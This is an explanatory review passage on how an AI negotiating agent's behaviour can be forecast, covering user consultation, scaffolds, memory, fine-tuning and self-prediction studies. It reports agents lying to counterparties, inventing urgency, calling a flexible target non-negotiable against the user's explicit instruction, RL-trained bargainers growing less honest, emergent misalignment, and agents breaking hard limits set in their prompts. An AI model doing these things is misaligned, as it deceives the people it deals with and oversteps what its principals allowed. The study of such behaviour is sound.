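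A buyer can reduce this uncertainty by rerunning the simulation from the actual conversation after each real message, instead of predicting the whole negotiation in advance. The conversation then already reflects earlier chance events, so her forecast of the next reply is uncertain only because of random sampling in that reply and any mistakes in her assumptions about the seller's prompt.

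## Agents with a user present or with added software

Rerunning the simulation after each message works only if the buyer's copy of the model has received the same text as the seller's agent. Between messages, the agent may have asked the seller about the buyer's last offer, looked up current trade-in prices or run a planning step that the buyer's copy lacks. The buyer sees none of these steps, and each can change the agent's reply.

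### Consulting the principal

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how an agent bargains when it can talk to its principal, whom they call the user. They ran seven bargaining games on eight models, 11,200 runs in all, with both agents in each run using the same model. In half the runs, both agents had only static instructions, which included their users' private values. In the other half, one agent had a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and had to ask for its user's private values. The user sent an opening message, answered questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal, but could not read what the two agents wrote to each other.

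The side with a user earned more, with an average gain equal to 13.7% of the highest average payout in each game. The percentage also depends on how a game counts payouts. In the car sale, the seller's payout is the whole price, so the gain of 1.4% would be about $150 on an $11,000 car. In a simpler sale, which counted only how far the price was above the seller's cost or below the buyer's value, the gain was 35.8%. In the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, a user made no significant difference.

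The gain depended on what the user said. When the user gave guidance at the start and then answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain fell to 7.0%. When the user gave only stock replies, there was no gain (−0.3%).

Pan and colleagues tested further variations with four of the models and some of the games, where the full gain was 24.0%. The gain was 24.2% when the agent was also given the private values, and 22.5% when the user could no longer approve the deal. So the advantage didn't come from how the agent learned the values or from the user's veto. The most likely remaining source is advice on how to bargain. If so, part of the 13.7% may come from having such advice, and a detailed playbook like those in the used-car experiment might provide much of it without a user present.

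The gain also depends on who gives the advice. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent in a game about splitting $100, the gain was 20.8% when Terra also played the user and 5.1% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. In a bike sale, the order reversed: the gain was 8.0% with Terra as the user and 13.7% with Sonnet. These users were simulated, and real sellers may be less consistent.

### Firmer offers and more false claims

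Agents with a user bargained harder. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive on average, although the effect varied between games and reversed in one. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and usually conceded less each time. If the seller of the Camry is advising his agent, a buyer who rehearses against an agent with static instructions will probably expect a quicker and cheaper deal than she gets.

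Anyone negotiating with an agent should also be wary of the limits it states. Agents presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.9% without. In one case, the user called a figure a strong target rather than a minimum and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told its counterparty that the figure was non-negotiable. Use of this tactic was almost uncorrelated with payouts (0.08).

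With a user present, the share of agents that misled the counterparty roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. Misleading conduct covers false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency and promises about things outside the deal. Most of the increase came from false statements about the negotiation, such as claiming that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. A counterparty can check such claims against her own record of the messages. Longer negotiations explain about a third of the increase. Even a user who gave only stock replies raised the rate to 3.7%, so asking for advice seems to affect an agent's honesty even when the replies are generic. The rates come from another model's judgements, which Pan and colleagues checked against one person's labels for only 20 negotiations.

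### The reaction depends on the model

The same user had very different effects on different models.

| Model | Average payout change | Lowest and highest change in any game | Agents that misled the counterparty, without and with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | +1.3% to +43.5% | 3.4%, 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | +1.5% to +33.7% | 4.1%, 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | −5.2% to +41.5% | 0.4%, 1.3% |
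| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | +0.7% to +35.3% | 2.8%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | −3.7% to +38.2% | 2.9%, 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | −2.8% to +43.8% | 0.9%, 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | −1.0% to +24.9% | 1.4%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | −22.9% to +25.6% | 4.9%, 8.1% |

How strongly an agent reacts to its setting therefore depends on its model. If a buyer knows that the seller's agent runs on Haiku, whether the seller is advising it should concern her more than if it ran on Terra. She can measure this reaction by running her own copy with and without a simulated user, but she still has to guess whether the seller is advising the real agent.

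Claude Sonnet 5's average gain with a user present was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). Pan and colleagues suggest that the model is less sensitive to a user's presence, but the results for single games suggest that large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. With a user, Sonnet earned 25.6% more in one sale and 22.9% less in a negotiation over an engineer's hourly rate. Haiku gained 37.9% in the same rate negotiation, which accounts for half of the gap between the two models' averages. Only $5 an hour separated the two sides' limits in that game, so each dollar was a fifth of the surplus. A buyer who relied on Sonnet's average would expect almost no effect and could be badly wrong in either direction.

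The effect of having a user present depended at least as much on the game as on the model. Averaged over models, it ranged from −0.7% to 35.8% across games, while each model's average across games ranged only from 1.7% to 19.0%. A model's reaction in one kind of negotiation is therefore a poor predictor of its reaction in another.

### What a negotiation scaffold does

A scaffold can also change how an agent bargains, even when no one is advising it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models with and without a scaffold, using cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. The scaffold makes the same model do two extra private steps before the agent writes each message.

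The scaffold first has the model update a written summary of the negotiation. The summary lists each side's current offers and the best package the other side has proposed so far. It also records where the other side has conceded or resisted, how much each issue seems to matter to them and what limits they appear to have, marking each as stated or guessed. The model then uses this summary to write a plan with a goal for the next message, tactics and a package to offer. Under the planning instructions, it should open ambitiously, trade away what matters more to the other side than to its own, change tactics that aren't working and accept a good enough deal. Finally, the model writes its message with the summary and plan in its context.

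In one job negotiation, the recruiter offered a salary of $140,000 with a $40,000 bonus, then cut the bonus to $25,000. The scaffold's summary still listed $40,000 as the recruiter's best bonus offer, and its plan included getting that amount back. A model without the scaffold could have found the earlier offer in the conversation, but nothing would have prompted it to look.

Each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times in each condition. On several issues, both sides could gain by trading. The table shows how much of the largest possible total gain the two copies achieved in negotiations that ended in a valid deal.

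| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

With the scaffold, weaker negotiators improved a lot and the strongest hardly changed, partly because GPT-5 had only four points left to gain. "Weaker" refers only to performance on this task. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model when it represented people in Project Deal, but without the scaffold it did worse here than most of the thirteen models.

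The scaffold also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the thirteen models from about 21 points to 11. A counterparty who knows the model but not whether it has a scaffold would therefore misjudge Gemini 2.5 Flash by much more than GPT-5. If most deployers used good scaffolds, knowing an agent's model would be less useful for predicting how well it finds joint gains.

When different models negotiated with one another over several issues, adding the scaffold to every agent changed the rankings. ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh and Grok 3 mini from eleventh to eighth. ERNIE's average share of the gains rose from 42% to 53%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 59% to 51%, presumably because its opponents improved more than it did. When agents haggled over a single price, ERNIE's share was 36% with or without the scaffold. So its improvement came from handling several issues together,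 and the scaffold would probably help it little in a negotiation over price alone, such as the sale of a Camry.

GPT-5 also bargained with business students over the price of a property. It got about 60% of the surplus on average, and its advantage was not significantly larger with the scaffold than without it (p = 0.21). For this model and task, ignoring the scaffold would have made predictions only slightly less accurate.

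With the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating payoffs fell from 80% to 57%, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that the added text overloads weaker models. The scaffold also affected how often models lied. The rate of lies fell from 27% to 19% for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose from 33% to 46% for GPT-4.1.

### Facts about the market and the other side

An agent also reacts to background information that a tool or its deployer gives it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models, now outdated, negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. The researchers created six scenarios that varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, and ran each with and without details of the house and comparable nearby properties. The table shows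 the range of median prices over the six scenarios.

| Model | With property details | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 in all six | $225,000 to $227,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $230,000 to $233,800 | $225,000 in all six |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $233,800 to $235,000 | $231,000 to $235,000 |
| o4-mini | $225,000 to $235,000 | $225,000 in all six |

The property details changed GPT-4.1-mini's price by at least half the surplus in all six scenarios, but didn't change GPT-4o-mini's in five of them. A counterparty simulating GPT-4.1-mini would therefore need to know whether it had a list of comparable sales, while one simulating GPT-4o-mini could mostly ignore this, at least in this game. GPT-4o-mini's results changed sharply in Liang and Xu's supply contract when they removed messages, so it may not be as steady under other changes.

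Bargaining power had little consistent effect. With property details, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. Shah and colleagues found that only this model conceded less readily when strong, and without property details it conceded more readily when strong. Running the models would have predicted their behavior better than reasoning from each side's position, as with patience in Liang and Xu's contract.

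### Live information and memory

A copy of the model contains no information from after its training. If the seller's agent looks up today's trade-in price and finds that it has dropped to $17,500, it can accept offers that the buyer's copy would refuse. The buyer can look up the same price and add it to her simulation if the source is public, but not if it is a private quote from a dealer.

Stock-trading experiments have shown that a copy of a model contains some information about the past. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash traded around company earnings announcements from before the end of its training data. It earned about 0.33% per announcement when it was given the company and dates, and 0.01% when it was not. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested Step-3.5-Flash without market data. The model still traded when it saw real stock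 names, but held cash when the names were disguised. Giving it research tools raised its median return by 1.5 to 2 percentage points compared with choosing from a fixed list of stocks, although it still lost money.

Memory is harder to account for, because the buyer can't look up what an agent has stored. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, such agents may keep notes on the current task, retrieve similar past episodes and consult a structured store of facts. A seller's agent might have a record that this buyer always raises her second offer. She took part in those earlier deals, but she doesn't know which of them the agent recorded or what it concluded from them.

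Models given the same memory software can store very different amounts in it. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for a month. For each model, they compared a basic agent with versions that each added one feature, such as a memory, written trading rules or a team of specialised agents under a manager. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one note, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 93.

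| Model | Change in return with memory, in points | Change in return with a team of agents, in points | Compliance with hard rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.5 | +2.5 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.9 | +3.7 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 | +2.6 | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | +2.9 | Not reported | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | −6.5 | −4.4 | 61% |

Adding the same software helped some models and hurt others, but each change in return was measured by comparing two accounts over one month, so much of it may be luck. The number of stored notes is better evidence that models use memory differently. None of these experiments shows how memory changes the terms an agent gets from a counterparty, because the agents traded at market prices rather than bargaining.

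### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The compliance rates matter more for negotiation, because a deployer can put a price floor either in the prompt or in a program that checks each deal. Zhao and colleagues put limits on borrowing and on holdings of any one asset in the prompt, and the models often broke them. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max frequently exceeded the single-asset limit, often because they made mistakes when adding a new order to their existing holdings.

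If the seller's floor of $18,000 is only in the prompt, his agent might accept $17,900 by mistake, and how likely that is depends on the model. If a working program enforces the floor, a buyer who knows about it can be certain that an offer of $17,900 will fail. She would still have to run the model to predict the agent's answer to $19,500, or what it would propose after the program blocked a deal.

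## Fine-tuned versions of the same model

A deployer can also fine-tune the model, which changes the model itself, unlike a price floor in code. Each training example adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired reply more likely. If the maker of the seller's app has trained a model on thousands of past car sales, the buyer can still rent the released model, but its weights differ from those of the seller's agent. Even with the same prompt and temperature, the two models can have different probabilities of accepting $19,500.

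In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor one of two given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores, such as for a low purchase price. To save computing power, deployers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

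### Four hundred examples of one game

Training on a few hundred examples can change a model's choices considerably. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on a game in which one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making the same decision. With one set of payoffs, each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 10.

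Lu and colleagues trained a "rational" version to maximize its own expected points and a "moral" version to maximize

(1 − κ) × (its expected points) + κ × (its expected points if the other player used the same strategy),

with κ = 0.5. Each version learned from 400 examples with different payoffs, and each example worked through the reasoning to the best choice.

They then tested both versions on this game and two others that were not in the training data. In the trust game, one player can invest money, and the other can return part of the gain or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other accepts or rejects it. The table shows how often each version made each choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs with 50 runs each.

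| Choice | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
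| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Averaged over the seven rows, a counterparty who always predicted GPT-4o's most common choice would be right 96% of the time for GPT-4o itself, 88% for the moral version and 73% for the rational one. With the rational version, she would predict every first move correctly but would be wrong every time the other player had cooperated first.

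Knowing the training goal would not have prevented all such errors. The rational version always cooperated when it moved first, although this often conflicted with its goal. With one set of payoffs, its stated beliefs about the other player implied that cooperating would earn it about 28 points and defecting 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that it learned this habit because they deliberately included many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10.

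A buyer can't necessarily reproduce such an agent by changing the prompt. When Lu and colleagues told the released GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates. They tested only short descriptions like this and acknowledge that detailed rules or examples might work better.

### How far the changes spread

Training on the game also changed how the models set prices. Lu and colleagues had two copies of each version compete as sellers over 300 rounds, in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, GPT-4o charged somewhat more than the competitive price, the rational version about that price, and the moral version less. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's prices the most and the moral version's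 the least. So fine-tuning can also change how strongly a model responds to its prompt, although each condition had only three runs.

The effects were less predictable on questions about self-driving cars. All three versions always said that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Lu and colleagues then asked each version how likely it was, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The rational version's average answer was 87.5 when the fellow passenger was a coworker. It was 20 when the passenger was a family member, compared with 66 for GPT-4o. The standard deviation for the family case was 40, which is possible only if the rational version answered 0 in about four fifths of the runs and 100 in the rest, so it never expressed the mild reluctance that someone relying on the average would expect.

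Training on attitudes to risk appears to spread less evenly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six small models to choose between lotteries as a person with a particular attitude to risk would. One set of targets values an amount of money x at

u(x) = x^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ),

or log x when θ = 1. A person with θ = 1 is cautious, and one with θ = −5 seeks risk. Consider a gamble with equal chances of $50 and $140, which pays $95 on average. The cautious person would value it the same as a certain $84, and the risk-seeker the same as a certain $125. If the alternative is a certain $100, only the risk-seeker gambles.

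After DPO, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B matched the risk-seeking target on 98% of new lottery choices and the cautious one on 92%. The highest achievable scores were 99.9% and 94%, because the targets included some randomness. Without training, putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not improve the match. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the trained versions differed most on financial risk and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life. A counterparty who knew that an agent had been trained to take financial risks would therefore have little reason to expect it to take other kinds of risk.

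Training that isn't about economics can also change a model's economic choices. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained the pretrained checkpoint of Mistral 7B, now an old model, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Asked about its attitude to risk, the model gave mostly neutral answers before this training, but 98% of its answers were risk-averse afterwards. It also invested less in a risky asset, and instructions to take risks did not easily reverse the change.

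"Emergent misalignment" is when training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on a broad range of other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They found no learning schedule that reduced this bad behavior while teaching the narrow task equally well.

They also found that the original model's internal activity while reading a test question helped predict how badly the narrowly trained version would answer it. The original model can therefore still contain useful information about a version whose behavior has changed. To use that information, a counterparty would need an open-weight model, and probably some fine-tuned versions to fit her predictions to.

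### Models trained to bargain

Training a model to negotiate can change the prices it negotiates a lot while leaving its manner almost unchanged. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to buy or sell groceries. In each round, both sides named a price, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus.

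They trained buyers in a setting where the buyer knew both reservation prices and the seller knew only its own. There, training lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $1,800 on the Camry. In three settings with different information, prices fell by 12% to 31% of the surplus. Training the seller instead raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer typically lost money.

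A simulation with the released model would therefore be badly wrong about such an agent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five other models without fine-tuning. When the buyer knew both reservation prices, it got only 32% to 37% of the surplus, so knowing more did not help it. If Qwen3-8B started from a similar level, fine-tuning raised the buyer's share from about a third to about 70%.

Trained agents also became less honest about their reservation prices. Another model rated their honesty from 0 to 4, and the ratings fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers, each in the setting where they had been trained. The training reward depended only on price and did not explicitly encourage deception.

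In one example, the original model and a version trained in both roles wrote nearly identical polite messages, but the trained version's offers went past the other side's reservation price. A classifier that identifies models by their style, like White and colleagues', might therefore still correctly identify the agent as Qwen3-8B, but the buyer would then run the original model's weights instead of the trained version's. Nobody has tested such a classifier on these agents.

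How long the training lasts also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of Qwen3-30B to buy products from an untrained copy of itself. For a buyer with budget B, a seller with cost C and a final price P, the reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

with 0 for no deal and −1 for offering more than the budget.

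Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its full budget. Within 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, but between rounds 12 and 20 its offers were often too low to reach a deal. Later it learned to support low offers with persuasion and closed more deals. A seller who rehearsed with the released model would expect the first offer to be close to the buyer's limit, so she could badly underestimate what the trained agent would pay. Even if she knew the agent had been trained to buy, she would not know whether it tends to deadlock or to persuade.

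### Before and after instruction training

A pretrained checkpoint and its instruction-trained version can behave very differently, although they share a name and most of their training. Three of Wang and colleagues' models came from the Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint. The table shows their scores on a risk questionnaire under three kinds of prompt. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The last column shows how often the best-fitting economic formula predicted their lottery choices.

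| Version | Neutral prompt | Told to take risks | Told to be cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Instruction-trained by Meta | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Trained by DeepSeek to reason | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

All three versions scored similarly with a neutral prompt. But changing the prompt from cautious to risk-taking moved the instruction-trained version's score by 27 points and the other two scores by about 10. A counterparty who compared the versions only under a neutral prompt would miss this difference. The instruction-trained version was also the easiest to predict with a formula, so further training does not always make a model less predictable.

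Instruction training also changes models' predictions of how people respond to offers. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pretrained checkpoints with their instruction-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. They measured how well the probability each model assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject" correlated with what people did. In bargaining, the pretrained checkpoint did better in 75 pairs and the instruction-trained version in 4. In the first round of bargaining, when there were no earlier offers, the instruction-trained version did better, by 61 to 32.

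These results measure how well models predict people, not how the models themselves bargain, but they show that two versions of a model can judge the same offer differently, especially later in a negotiation. Someone simulating an AI agent should therefore use the version the agent runs on, even if the pretrained version is better at predicting humans.

### What survives, and how often it matters

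A released model's behaviour can still predict that of a lightly fine-tuned version well. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training barely changed first moves, judgements about accidents or accuracy on short factual questions. Released models also have fairly stable tendencies. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by risk attitude on three tasks, and the order was nearly the same each time for five of them. But it did not test whether fine-tuning would preserve that order.

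Many deployers only write prompts, as in Project Deal and the used-car experiment. Someone selling one car has little reason to train a model, but a company that negotiates thousands of contracts has more to gain and may already have transcripts to train on. Training need not be prohibitively expensive. Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with 400 computer-generated examples, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' main training runs each took up to a day on eight processors.

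Outsiders can't easily tell how common fine-tuned agents are. Staufer and colleagues' index lists the model families behind most of its agents, but readers can't tell from a family name whether a deployer has changed the weights. A buyer who meets the same agent repeatedly can check whether its offers match those of the released model. A consistent mismatch might come from fine-tuning, but a hidden prompt or scaffold could also cause one.

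### Several versions under one name

Even without fine-tuning, a model's name may not identify its weights. Lu and colleagues used the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, and the "2507" in the full name of Liu, Chen and colleagues' model marks a version from July 2025. A deployer may choose a dated version or a general name, which the provider may later point to a newer version. If the provider does so, the buyer's rehearsal from last month could be out of date even though the seller has changed nothing.

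None of these experiments compared two dated versions of one model, so it is unclear how much bargaining changes between them. Larger updates can matter. When Lu and colleagues gave the same games to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, cooperation fell to almost zero, although both still accepted offers in the ultimatum game. These are reasoning models with different names, so the change is probably larger than it would be between two versions of GPT-4o. A buyer who knows only that the seller's agent runs on "an OpenAI model" could expect almost complete cooperation or almost none, depending on which model she rehearsed with.

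## Tests in which one model predicts another

A buyer can forecast what the seller's agent will do by rehearsing with a copy of the seller's base model. She can also describe the situation to a model, either the same one or a different one, and ask it for a prediction.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a seller's agent will accept $19,500 for a Camry. She could run a copy of the agent's base model with her guess at the seller's instructions. If her guess is correct and the agent has no fine-tuning or scaffold, the copy's answer can differ from the agent's only because of sampling. She could instead ask a model to forecast the agent's reply. The forecast can be wrong even if she shows the model the seller's exact instructions, because the model has to work out the agent's reply instead of producing one. But asking for a forecast makes it easier to allow for what she doesn't know. She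 can say that the seller's lowest price is probably between $17,000 and $19,000 and ask for a probability. With the copy, she would have to run simulations with many different lowest prices and average the results.

Rehearsal means running the counterparty's base model with a guessed prompt to forecast its choices. A limited search found no study that directly tested this by scoring the forecasts on held-out choices. Liang and Xu's self-play results predicted cross-play badly, but they had written all the prompts, so none had to be guessed. There is more evidence on asking models for forecasts, on predicting a model's decisions from its other answers, and on whether agents profit from knowing more about a counterparty.

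### Asking a model about itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own replies. For example, a model saw the start of a Wikipedia sentence and had to predict the second character of the text it would add. Other questions asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual task in a separate conversation, at temperature zero, and compared its reply with the prediction.

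Without special training, models were bad at predicting their own behavior. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4% on six kinds of task that were not in the training data.

The researchers trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior to test whether those records explained the improvement.

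| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's choices much less accurately than Llama did. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage of self-prediction was less than one percentage point for GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the experiment. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model can have access to facts about itself that are not in its training data.

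All these models are now old, but their age doesn't affect the comparison with simulation. The correct answer was whatever the model wrote at a temperature of zero, so running it again on the same text would have given that answer almost every time. When the model was asked for a prediction instead, it was right less than half the time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to know what a model does in a situation could "simply run the model" on it. A buyer who can write down the seller's likely instructions would therefore do better to run a copy of the seller's model than to ask it for a prediction.

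Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behavior changes, and found that they partly did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where this changed its replies, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Such predictions would help someone who could question the fine-tuned version, but a buyer can normally rent only the released one.

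The advantage of self-prediction disappeared when Binder and colleagues tested a behavior closer to bargaining, which was whether a model abandons its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" They trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict when Llama would do so. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, while guessing would have scored 50%. For a broad tendency such as giving way under pressure, a good record of past behavior may be as useful as access to the model.

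Models also failed to predict features of their longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a short reply by internally working out its first few words, which would not work for a long one. An agent that reasons for several paragraphs before accepting or rejecting an offer would be hard to predict for the same reason.

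### Whether similarity explains self-prediction

GPT-4o and Llama differ in training data, size and design, and GPT-4o might predict Llama badly for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested self-prediction on nearly identical models.

One study tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, it calculated which sentence the model was more likely to produce and also asked the model which was better. It then correlated each model's answers with that model's own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them before training. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a model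 that differs only in this way.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of its near-twins and other models in its family about as well as they matched its own. The correlation was 0.03 lower for unrelated models. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

This does not refute the earlier finding, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. They also acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result. A better test would be to train both a model and its near-twin on records of the model's behavior, then see whether the model still predicted itself better than the near-twin did.

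Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts part of each side's case in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He interprets the experiments as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to its own learned concepts. But he doesn't think the experiments show that a model examines its own processing when predicting itself. He would call the ability "self-modeling" and keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

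A buyer cares whether the seller's model gives better forecasts, not why, so she doesn't need to settle this dispute. If similarity is what matters, a close relative of the seller's model might forecast almost as well, which would help a buyer who isn't sure of the exact version. However, the correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so a model's answers when asked account for at most about 6% of the variance in what it is inclined to write.

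Asking a model about a hidden setting may not work either. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), four GPT and Gemini models judged from a single sentence whether the model that wrote it had run at a high or low temperature. They were no more accurate than chance, whether the sentence came from the same model or another one. They nearly always answered "high" when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when it had asked for a factual one. A buyer who shows her copy of the model one message from the seller's agent is therefore unlikely to learn the agent's temperature, though a long record of messages might contain more evidence.

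### Predicting decisions from a model's other answers

A buyer could also question her copy about a situation and use its answers to predict a decision she hasn't tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well this works outside bargaining. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

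Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether the patient had kidney disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder's predictor was a statistical formula, not another language model. It assumed that a single hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

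logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The ratio −α/β sets how strong the belief must be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and β sets how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose a model is equally likely to screen a patient or not when z is 0.2. With β = 4, it would screen 4% of the time at z = 0.1 and 90% of the time at z = 0.3. With β = 1, it would screen 31% and 63% of the time, so even someone who knew z exactly would often predict its choice wrongly. The most capable models behaved more like the example with β = 4, and the weaker ones more like the example with β = 1.

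After fitting the formula on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, estimated z from the model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance. If a model screened only one of two patients, concordance measures how often the predictor had given that patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5, and the predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. A predictor can rank patients correctly and still put the cut-off in the wrong place, so these scores don't mean that it got 80% to 95% of decisions right. The predictions also explained about 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' answers.

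For the best models, a single request for a probability provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. The share was noticeably lower for weaker models.

### When the framing or the subject changes

Some of the 13 decisions were the same choice in different words. A prompt could contain an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, a statement that missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary screening, or an offer of a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who wanted the best average result would say yes in all three versions whenever the probability was above one third.

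Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of these framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three subject areas, then changed framing and subject together. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained about 60% to 80% of the variance, compared with 60% to 90% originally. This suggests a modest loss, although the two ranges cover different sets of decisions. The loss was larger for Werewolf decisions when they fitted the predictor to the other two subjects using only the answers about likelihood.

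Predictions for the weaker models lost much more accuracy. These models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the equivalent screening decision. A buyer who tested such a model with one description of a deal could easily be wrong about how it would treat the same deal described differently. Her test results would be a more reliable guide if the model were a strong one.

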